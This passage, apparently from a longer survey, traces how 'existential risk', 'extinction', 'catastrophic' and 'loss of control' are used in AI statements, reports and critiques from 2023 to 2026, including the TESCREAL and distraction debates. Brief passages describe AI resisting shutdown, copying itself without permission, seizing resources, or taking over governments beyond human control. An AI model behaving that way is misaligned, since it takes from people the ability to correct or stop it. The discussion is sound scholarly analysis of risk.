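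This time the organisers explained their bluntness. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that it can be "difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks". They hoped a succinct statement would "open up discussion". Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", according to Michael Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. These remarks explain why the organisers wanted to talk about the worst outcome, but not why they called it "extinction" instead of "existential risk". Hendrycks knew the other term, because he had co-written a paper called "X-risk Analysis for AI Research" the year before.

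The (phrase) "global priority" also appears in the title of Bostrom's 2013 paper, though the 2023 statement's wording may not come from there. Unlike Bostrom, the statement's signatories did not distinguish extinction from disasters that people can recover from. They listed extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war and did not mention future generations or lost potential, so someone who cared only about people now alive could sign the statement.

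Vincent returned to the older word, reporting that the centre had persuaded industry leaders to voice their concern that AI is "a potential existential threat to humanity". The headline of his article used "extinction" for the same danger.

### Governments choose other words

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The declaration describes a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most capable AI models, but it does not use the words "existential" or "extinction".

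The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration did not define "catastrophic". In its ordinary sense, the word covers both a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals across a continent and the death of everyone. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mentioned "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do something other than what people want. They also agreed that countries could classify risks according to their "national circumstances". ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reported that some people thought the agreement needed to be more specific.

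The declaration does not explain its vocabulary, so it does not support the guess that governments found an undefined word easier to agree on, or the guess that they wanted to avoid the language of a movement.

The summit also led to a regular scientific assessment. In its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call one category of danger "loss of control", meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". They class this as a malfunction, alongside everyday failures such as made-up information and faulty code, and say that current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks.

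In their executive summary, Bengio and colleagues do not say what would happen to people after they lost control of AI, and they do not use "existential", "extinction" or "catastrophic". They explain that they concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI because these are the most uncertain, which makes careful analysis especially valuable, and because other bodies assess the broader effects of AI. That explains why the report covers loss of control but omits bias and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. It does not explain why they chose the name "loss of control".

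The name has a practical advantage. To call a danger existential in Bostrom's sense, researchers have to judge how it would permanently affect humanity's prospects. It is easier to study now whether people can still control an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out a research agenda, suggests tracking early signs of a loss of control, such as systems that copy themselves without permission or resist being shut down. Researchers can test for these without agreeing on what a good future looks like.

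Companies have avoided the question in a similar way. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated a "Frontier AI Safety Framework" in 2025, a document describing how the company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Some risk management relies on "if-then" commitments, which require a developer to take certain precautions if its model shows a certain dangerous ability. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Because the model's ability triggers a rule like this, a company can apply it without first deciding whether an attack with such a weapon would be existential, catastrophic or less severe.

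Official terms can be ambiguous too. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for the results of widespread use of AI, such as job losses and weaker critical thinking. They point out that the European Union's AI Act uses the same term for risks of "large-scale harm" from general-purpose models.

### Statements for larger coalitions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised another appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The dangers appear only in an introductory paragraph, which mentions economic obsolescence and disempowerment, loss of freedom and control, national security risks and "even potential human extinction".

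A person could therefore sign because of any one of these concerns. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who had served under Barack Obama. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The organisers said they wanted to publicise how many experts and public figures opposed a rush to superintelligence. They did not say that they had left extinction out of the main sentence to attract more such signatories.

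Some signatories, speaking only for themselves, stated the danger more strongly. In a comment quoted by The Daily Beast, Russell explained his support for the statement by describing superintelligence as a technology that, "according to its developers, has a significant chance to cause human extinction".

Employees of AI companies used even more guarded language in "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that 1,224 of them signed in late July 2026. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow the automated development of AI if that became necessary. They feared that AI might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and said that society might need more time to address "emerging risks". The letter does not contain the words "existential", "extinction" or "catastrophic".

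In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the fact that the letter did not spell out "the full nature or scope of the existential threats we face", because this let people support its request without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the same vagueness was a fault. He complained that readers might take "emerging risks" to mean AI models that break out of secure computer systems and hack companies, while some signatories meant machines that displace humanity altogether.

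Fortune (2026) also found the letter "notably careful and slightly vague", but suggested another reason, that the wording was perhaps a response to the regulatory environment. The government had restricted the release of powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI that summer.

All three were outsiders interpreting the letter, and nobody who wrote it confirmed either explanation. Individual signatories' comments fit Mowshowitz's reading fairly well. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" in which people must coordinate "to survive", while his colleague Dean Ball did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. Both could sign the letter as worded, but Ball might not have signed one about extinction. Their comments do not show whether the letter's writers chose the wording for that reason.

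Different wording is also poor evidence that people changed their minds. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed both the 2023 statement about extinction and the 2026 letter that does not mention extinction, and he may have been just as worried both times.

The main texts compare as follows, leaving aside footnotes and lists of signatories:

| Text | "Existential" | "Extinction" | "Catastrophic" | "Control" |
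|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No | No | Only of other technologies | "loss of control of our civilization" |
| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | No | No | Yes | "issues of control" |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | No | In the introduction | No | In the introduction; "controllably" in the statement |
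| International report, February 2026, executive summary | No | No | No | "loss of control" |
| Pacing letter, July 2026 | No | No | No | "understand or control the resulting systems" |

The table does not show that "existential risk" fell out of use, because people choose the words of a joint statement with unusual care and often speak differently on their own. Mowshowitz, for example, wrote of "existential risks" while praising a letter that avoided that phrase. To find out whether journalists or politicians used the term more or less over these years, someone would have to count it in a fixed set of newspapers or parliamentary debates and adjust for the overall increase in writing and talk about AI.

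### Narrowing the outcome, widening the route

Scholars kept using "existential risk", but not always in the same sense. In January 2025, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues complained in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that people described the dangers of AI as "extreme", "large-scale", "catastrophic" or "existential" without making clear whether these were different categories. They found the problem on both sides of the debate. Aidan Gomez, who objected to the focus on existential risk at the 2023 summit, switched between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". Bengio, who took the danger seriously, seemed to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a single article.

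Swoboda and colleagues knew philosophers such as Ord also counted permanent collapse and inescapable dystopias as existential catastrophes. But they thought current discussions of AI were mostly about extinction, so they proposed that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of human extinction. Torres had made much the same observation about general usage ten years earlier. Like Torres, they relied on examples rather than a count, which are good evidence that prominent people mix up the terms but weaker evidence of what most people mean by them.

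Swoboda and colleagues propose a definition of "AI x-risk" that narrows the outcome but allows different causes. They discuss how AI could cause extinction if someone used it to create a deadly pathogen, or if an AI system escaped human control and pursued its own goals. Even on this narrow definition, the term therefore covers human misuse of AI as well as loss of control.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) kept a broader definition, which covers both human extinction and "an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive". A collapse that left a few million people in permanent misery would meet her definition but not the narrower proposal's. She was mainly interested in how such an outcome might come about.

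She also noticed that "risk" has at least four meanings. It can mean an unwanted event, the event's cause, the event's probability, or that probability multiplied by the size of the loss. In her example of the last meaning, a chatbot has a 1% chance of giving incorrect medical advice and the average liability claim costs $500,000, so the risk per consultation is $5,000. Two people who call AI "an existential risk" might therefore be making different claims, one that AI could cause a catastrophe and the other that the expected loss from it is enormous. Only the second claim requires putting a value on the loss, and that value can depend heavily on the number of future people.

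In the usual picture, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, AI x-risk concerns abrupt, large-scale events that wipe out humanity or permanently reduce its potential. In one of her illustrations, a machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. The textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig attribute this illustration to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and it closely resembles Bostrom's example from 2002.

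Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". In her account, a disturbance starts in one place, spreads through connected systems, and grows as each failure causes others, much as the loss of one power station can overload the rest of a grid. Eventually the whole system reaches a threshold where even a modest shock can bring it down.

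Her scenario for this is set in 2040 and called the "perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement:

- Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
- Criminals break into household devices such as refrigerators and use them together to attack power grids and communication networks.
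- Small private laboratories use AI to develop more dangerous pathogens.
- Governments watch their citizens so widely that people censor themselves.
- Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and new ones have not replaced them.

None of these would end civilisation by itself, but together they could leave a society unable to cope with a crisis it would once have survived. Kasirzadeh compares this with the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission is minor but the total may cause irreversible change.

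If the accumulative hypothesis is right, the usual division between "existential" and "social" risks of AI is misleading, because someone trying to reduce misinformation or surveillance might also be reducing existential risk. Hinton had told CNN in 2023 that his concerns were different from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Critch and Krueger had already suggested that problems of fairness and accountability could become matters of existential safety.

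But societies often recover from unemployment, propaganda and cyberattacks, so including these harms in such a scenario does not make them existential. The hypothesis is incomplete without a reason why societies would fail to recover this time. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social risk has existential implications, and leaves setting critical thresholds to further work. Until researchers can estimate those thresholds, they will find it hard to distinguish a dangerous accumulation from a long list of serious but separate problems.

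### A comfortable world without control

An imaginary case shows how all these terms differ. Suppose AI systems come to run every government, factory and army. Everyone has a home, good medical care and plenty of free time, and nobody died in the change. But people have permanently lost the ability to overrule the systems or switch them off.

| Definition or term | How it classifies this world |
|---|---|
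| Extinction alone, as Swoboda and colleagues propose | Not an existential catastrophe, since everyone survives |
| Bostrom's 2013 definition | Depends on how much desirable development the machines and humans can still achieve |
| Ord's definition | Probably an existential catastrophe, because people can no longer choose among most of the futures once open to them |
| Kasirzadeh's definition | Depends on whether people can thrive without governing themselves |
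| Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold for a global catastrophe | Not a global catastrophe, if the change caused few deaths and little economic damage |
| "Loss of control" in Bengio and colleagues' report | Loss of control, however comfortable people are |

Bostrom's verdict would depend on the machines. If they are conscious and build a great civilisation, much of the potential he cares about may survive. If not, he could call the result a flawed realisation, or permanent stagnation if the machines stop advancing before they reach technological maturity.

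Under Greaves's test, whether the change is an existential catastrophe depends on how much value is lost along with people's freedom. If humanity's future is worth 100 before the change, the comfortable world 30 and extinction 0, the change destroys 70% of the value that extinction would destroy. That makes it an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50% but not if it is 90%.

The way the change happened doesn't affect any of these verdicts, but it does affect whether the case fits Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses. A sudden takeover would fit the decisive hypothesis if it permanently reduced humanity's potential. But people might hand over control gradually, letting machines make one decision after another because the machines decide better. That would fit neither hypothesis, because the decisive one requires an abrupt event and the other requires a build-up of disruptions that ends in collapse,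 and nothing in this world collapses. The *Singapore Consensus* covers a gradual handover, because its definition of loss of control includes "passively ceding control".

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on how to respond to such incidents, has trouble classifying cases of this kind. Its main text adopts a definition from the international report under which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and takes this to limit the subject to catastrophic or existential risks. The paper then concedes in a footnote that even when people cannot regain control, the result will not always be extinction or catastrophe, and might instead be the "complete marginalization of humanity" for an indefinite time. The definitions disagree about whether marginalisation in comfort is a catastrophe.

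One change to the case shows that "loss of control" cannot simply replace "existential risk". If people could still shut the machines down, but only by enduring twenty years of hunger, regaining control would be extremely costly, so this would still count as loss of control on the paper's definition. But if people could then recover, the loss would not be permanent, and Bostrom would not call it existential.

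If terrorists used an AI system to design a virus that killed everyone, even the narrowest definition of existential risk would cover this. But the system would have done what its users asked, so nobody would have lost control of it. Bengio and colleagues deal with AI-assisted biological weapons in a different section, under malicious use.

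## The charge that the term serves a movement and distracts from present harms, 2022 to 2026

While governments and the writers of open letters were choosing other words, some researchers in AI ethics were attacking talk of "existential risk". They said that the idea descends from eugenics, that a rich movement spreads it, and that it draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. These objections had little to do with the term's definition. Critics often treat them as a single claim, but any one of them could be true while the others are false. For example, an idea that descends from eugenics could still describe a real danger, and a rich movement could buy too much influence even if its ideas had no such origin.

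Timnit Gebru has made all of these claims. She co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when she refused to take her name off a paper about biases in large language models. According to TIME, she says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to do research outside the big technology companies.

### The argument from eugenics

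In April 2024 Gebru and Torres published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in the online journal *First Monday*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, roughly in the order the movements appeared. Extropians were transhumanists, and Bostrom posted his draft on their mailing list in 2001. Singularitarians expect people to create a superhuman intelligence soon, cosmists hope to fill space with posthuman minds, and rationalists belong to the community that Yudkowsky founded.

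Torres had a practical reason for the acronym. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres points out that Bostrom alone had ties to several of the movements, and that spelling out such ties for everyone named in the paper would have been "unmanageable". In the same discussion, Gebru said she was mainly interested in the connection with eugenics.

Jaiswal (2025) sets out the history behind that connection in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Francis Galton and his followers wanted to improve the human "stock" by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. This first wave of eugenics declined in the 1970s. In the 1990s, proponents of a second wave hoped to use genetic engineering and other biotechnology to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres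 see transhumanism as the link between the two waves. The Star's *The fight over a ‘dangerous’ ideology shaping AI debate* notes that Julian Huxley, the biologist who coined the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society.

Gebru and Torres connect existential risk to the bundle's beliefs about how history will end. People in these movements expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to bring either paradise or doom, which Gebru and Torres call "two sides of the same coin". The people who warn that AGI may kill everyone are often the same people who promise that it will cure every disease, and both claims depend on AGI being possible and enormously powerful.

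Gebru and Torres also claim that the old prejudices survived. One piece of evidence is in Bostrom's 2002 paper defining existential risk, which listed "dysgenic pressures" among its crunches. This was the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children until the species became less capable. Bostrom thought evolution was so slow that other developments would overtake this process before it mattered. In January 2023 he apologised for racist posts he wrote on an internet forum in the 1990s, and said he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood". Beckstead, whose thesis supplied much of the argument for longtermism, had written that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries are more innovative and productive.

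This is good evidence that some founders of the field held, or at least entertained, ideas that eugenicists also held. It is weaker evidence for the paper's main conclusion, that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, because people can pursue a goal for different reasons from those who first proposed it. Companies, for example, expect to make money. Torres told AFP, which wrote the article in The Star, that profit motivated much of the debate about extinction. If so, it could motivate much of the building too. Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone who wants to build AGI holds these views. Globaia, in a simplified guide to the paper, adds that many people working on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies.

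### Bengio, Bostrom and the bundle

Gebru had used the label for individuals before the paper came out. When Yoshua Bengio wrote a blog post in May 2023 about how "rogue AI" might arise, Gebru responded that he had "decided to FULLY align himself with the #TESCREAL bundle", and mentioned that he prominently cited people like Bostrom. People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite’s AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023) quoted her post and added that Bengio had signed the pause letter, which it described as "rooted in longtermism".

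Citing someone is weak evidence of full alignment with them. Bengio could use Bostrom's reasoning about machines with badly chosen goals without sharing his hopes for posthumanity, let alone his views on intelligence. The pause letter itself cited Gebru's paper on large language models. By her standard, that aligned the letter with her, yet she rejected it within days.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan grants that the acronym names something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay would mean the deaths of sick and hungry people whom AI could have saved. They disagree about almost everything in AI policy, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should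 spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and equal laws.

Brennan complains that Torres treats these shared assumptions as a single creed. An effective altruist may accept the arguments for worrying about advanced AI but reject transhumanism. A person can also fear AI while opposing every movement in the acronym, as Torres does. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has written that a global catastrophe is almost certainly a matter of time if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate.

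### When an idea's origin matters

Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim merely because of its origin. Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which scientists of every political persuasion still use. Anyone can likewise examine the argument that a machine far more intelligent than people would kill them if its goals left them out, and no step in that argument depends on Julian Huxley's career.

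Origins matter more when people have to take a personal judgement on trust, such as Bostrom's 25% or Ord's 1 in 10. If such estimates come from a circle that has long expected AI to transform everything, outsiders have a reason to give them less weight and can look for estimates from people outside the circle. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. This is also a judgement, but it does not depend on Bostrom or Ord being unbiased.

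History can also help readers notice a value judgement in a definition. Bostrom's transhumanism explains why his scheme counts permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone lives well. But readers who disagree should object to the judgement itself, as Cremer and Kemp do, which requires no knowledge of eugenics.

Some critics read parts of Bostrom's philosophy into his definition of existential risk that it doesn't contain. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) says Bostrom's 2002 essay defines existential risk as a failure to reach technological maturity or to spread beyond Earth. Neither condition appears in the 2002 definition, though Grba is right that Bostrom hoped for a technologically advanced future.

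The most useful argument in the TESCREAL paper does not depend on the history either. Gebru and Torres say that engineers test a product against its intended uses, and that nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. They recommend building "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. An engineer could agree with them without knowing anything about Galton. Someone who fears extinction could also agree, because a narrow system, such as one that only reads X-rays, is unlikely to take over the world.

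Alice Crary also attacks longtermists over race, basing her case on what they now believe. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), she objects that theories of existential risk treat deaths from climate change as less urgent because some people will survive, when those deaths fall mostly on racialised and Indigenous groups. She says her objections are "not at base about" the fact that white men at an elite university invented the doctrine, or that some of them have made racist statements. If she describes longtermists' beliefs fairly, her objection would be serious even if none of them had made such statements.

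### FTX and the money behind the movement

On 11 November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX declared bankruptcy. Its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had committed an enormous fraud. He was one of the biggest funders of effective altruism, and had known MacAskill since 2012, when MacAskill advised him to earn money to give away. Later that month Gebru published an article in *Wired*, "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". She argued that billionaires sympathetic to the movement were using their money to shape AI research, and were helping to build the systems they claimed to fear in the name of saving humanity.

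FTX's collapse made some of the sums public. According to Crary, the company's charitable Future Fund had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which MacAskill advised, and about $7 million to fellowships and prizes at organisations connected with him. These commitments to the movement's own institutions totalled about $36 million, and MacAskill was also one of the fund's advisers.

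FTX's fraud is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous, since donors to cancer research have committed fraud too. But the grants show that a few people could decide which organisations grew, and that some of them had roles at both the funder and the recipient. A researcher who doubted the importance of existential risk would probably have found it harder to get this money. If so, the number of people writing about the subject partly reflects what donors wanted to fund and is not a reliable measure of expert opinion.

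Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how the AI safety community sustains itself. Their paper, "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", appeared in the same issue of *First Monday* as the TESCREAL paper. They argue that the community's web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research and prize competitions reinforce one another, and that the people who take part then move into companies, universities and policy organisations. This explains the spread of the vocabulary better than a list of rich men does. A student might meet the term "x-risk" on a forum, enter a competition about it, and use it in a job a year later. Economists and physicists also have their own journals, prizes and career paths, but members of the AI safety community are unusual in often sharing moral beliefs about what their research is for.

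Some of the money has gone into politics. In September 2025, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp wrote in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research. They added that in 2022 its Technology Policy Fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. They call this "direct institutional influence". The placement did provide access, and the movement paid for it because it wanted to influence policy. But to show that it changed anything, they would need to know what Katz advised and what Heinrich would have done without him.

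The size of the funding also depends on whose money is counted. Gebru and Torres list Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Altman, Moskovitz, Buterin, Bankman-Fried and Andreessen among the rich supporters of TESCREAL ideologies or their vision of the future, and say that these people have contributed tens of billions of dollars. But Andreessen opposes those who want to slow AI down, so he is very unlikely to be paying to spread their warnings. Open Philanthropy's $336 million over several years is a little over 1% of the $25.2 billion that investors put into generative AI in 2023 alone. A small sum can still matter in policy, where one adviser may be the only person in an office who knows the subject.

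Some of the best-known people who warn about AI did not come from the movement. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio made their names in mainstream neural network research decades before effective altruism existed, and Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly to criticise the industry freely. Their warnings are not fully independent of the movement, since Bengio had read Bostrom. But reading an argument is different from being paid to believe it, and both men were well placed to spot technical mistakes in it. The funding explains why they found institutes, books and a ready-made term in 2023, but not why the argument convinced them.

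### The distraction argument

People feared that talk of superintelligence would crowd out other problems even before ChatGPT. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo warned in *Nature* in 2016 that misguided fears about AI might divert resources. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), an interview study, found experts who thought stories about existential risk were important but might distract from pressing current issues. One said that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark tell "wonderful stories" that make the subject easy to talk about, but that this does not mean the greatest risk lies there.

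The pause letter turned this worry into a public dispute. On 31 March 2023 Gebru, Emily Bender and their two listed co-authors on the language model paper responded to the letter in a statement on DAIR's website. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. But they thought its talk of powerful digital minds came from longtermism and drew attention away from actual harms. They listed these as the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulators to make companies open about how they build their systems and accountable for what those systems do.

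That June the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and a week later the *Washington Post* ran a dismissive article about students' interest in the AI apocalypse. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a paper on how the public debate handles risk, treats both as attempts to dismiss the question. Torres explained why the distraction might work, telling AFP in the article The Star carried that human extinction is "so much more sensational and captivating" than Kenyan workers earning $1.32 an hour.

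A stronger accusation is that companies encourage the distraction because it suits them. Gebru and Torres say on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's web page about the paper, that the movement to build AGI uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Loi and colleagues explain why a company might lose little by using such language. The warnings cost it nothing if AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if AI kills everyone. A law about biased hiring software, by contrast, could cost it money next year. *Effective obfuscation*, a blog note, quotes the writer Molly White, who thinks that promises of an AI utopia and fears of an apocalypse both serve to distract people from badly paid labour, biased algorithms and artists' rights.

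Crary's version of the charge is about how people compare harms, not how much time they spend on each. She says longtermists ask whether global heating will cause extinction or "only" kill billions, and that this question makes present suffering look minor. Ord had argued that environmental damage is more likely to cause extinction indirectly, by making politics unstable, than directly. Crary does not see why being indirect should make the damage less urgent, and she suspects that longtermists prefer dangers they can address without changing the economic system.

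Brennan replies that the disagreement is about facts. If there is a one in a thousand chance that climate change will cause human extinction, a longtermist has more reason to act on it than other people do, and might even consider temporarily banning aeroplanes. Brennan says longtermists put AI first only because they think it is more dangerous. The one in a thousand figure is Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe, not extinction, so even a defender of the movement can confuse the two. Brennan is probably right that longtermism raises the importance of the climate. But Crary's objection is about rank, and a cause can become more important and still rank below another for funding.

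Loi and colleagues make a similar argument with arithmetic. Multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost infinite number of future lives gives a value that no present harm can match. In principle, they say, work on present harms and work on long-term safety could inform each other, but not while the method of comparison always ranks long-term safety first. They also suspect that this method undervalues dangers with complicated causes. In their example, human rights violations weaken democracies, which then fail to cooperate and so fail to stop an existential threat. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis has a similar structure.

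The point about multiplication does not apply to Nanda or anyone else who fears AI for the sake of people now alive.

### Testing the argument's premises

Swoboda and colleagues tried to turn the complaint into a proper argument. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. If such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

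They then ask whether warnings about extinction cause each effect. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, but they think ChatGPT explains this better than the warnings do. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. And frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened people tend to demand more of it.

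Their best example involving politicians is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. In that case, concern about future danger did not prevent action on present harms. But lawmakers had spent time passing the bill he vetoed, and nobody knows what they would otherwise have done with that time. An example from one state also cannot settle a claim about politics in general.

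Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but they allow that some distraction may occur. For instance, someone worried about bias might spend money cleaning a model's training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. That is a reason to check their evidence carefully, but rejecting their reasoning because of it would be another genetic fallacy.

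### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi, tested whether warnings about extinction make people worry less about present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), reported three survey experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

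Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential threats, a second only about immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, and a third only about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

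The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, which makes false positives more likely, so they adjusted their P-values. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
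| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If they also distracted people as critics fear, concern about immediate harm should have fallen, but in the first study it rose. Only one of the seven results for immediate harm points towards distraction. In the second study, the perceived impact of immediate harm fell by 0.42, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. The same measure rose slightly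 in the larger third study.

That near miss matters more than the paper's title suggests. The third study was not an exact repetition, because it had no British participants and asked everyone to rate every harm instead of one of each kind. Still, the most reasonable reading is that seeing five alarming headlines has little or no effect on how much people worry about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Participants in every group, including those who had just read about existential threats, also rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones.

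*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, cited the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". It noted that Hoes had called the existential threat "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result, and so was hardly biased in its favour. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

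The design cannot support much more than that. Participants rated each harm separately, so they could rate all of them highly without having to choose, as a newspaper editor with one front page or a minister with one bill to introduce must. The control group read no headlines, whereas in ordinary life a story about extinction may take the place of a story about biased software. All the headlines in the existential group described a danger, so the experiments tested the effect of a kind of story, not of the words "existential risk".

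Other research suggests that warnings of extinction do not affect people very strongly. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to connect extinction with their own lives. Concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who talk about extinction are more likely to lose the public's interest than to distract it from present harms.

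### Lawmakers, funders and official reports

Critics such as Loi and colleagues worry mostly about institutions, where attention and money are limited. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which individuals stop caring about present harms. But it leaves open the effect on regulators' attention, research funding and the choice of experts. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around social, economic and environmental harms that researchers have already documented.

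To measure such a gap, someone would have to compare what institutions did with what they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction, which nobody can observe directly. A researcher could look for places where money for existential risk arrived suddenly, and see whether grants for work on bias or labour then fell compared with similar places. The answer may differ between funders. Brennan points out that Open Philanthropy funds charities that mainly help people now as well as those that mainly help people in the future, so a dollar for AI safety might come from the money for malaria nets rather than from a fund for fairness research.

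Bengio and colleagues dropped bias and copyright from the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* and left AI's broader effects to other bodies. This is a sensible division of labour if governments also read those bodies' reports. If they read only this one, they will read less about bias than they did a year earlier, so the report may be a case of a visibility gap. But the executive summary avoids the word "existential", and any attention the report takes away from bias goes to "emerging risks" and "loss of control".

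## How opponents of AI regulation turned the word into a dismissal, 2023 to 2026

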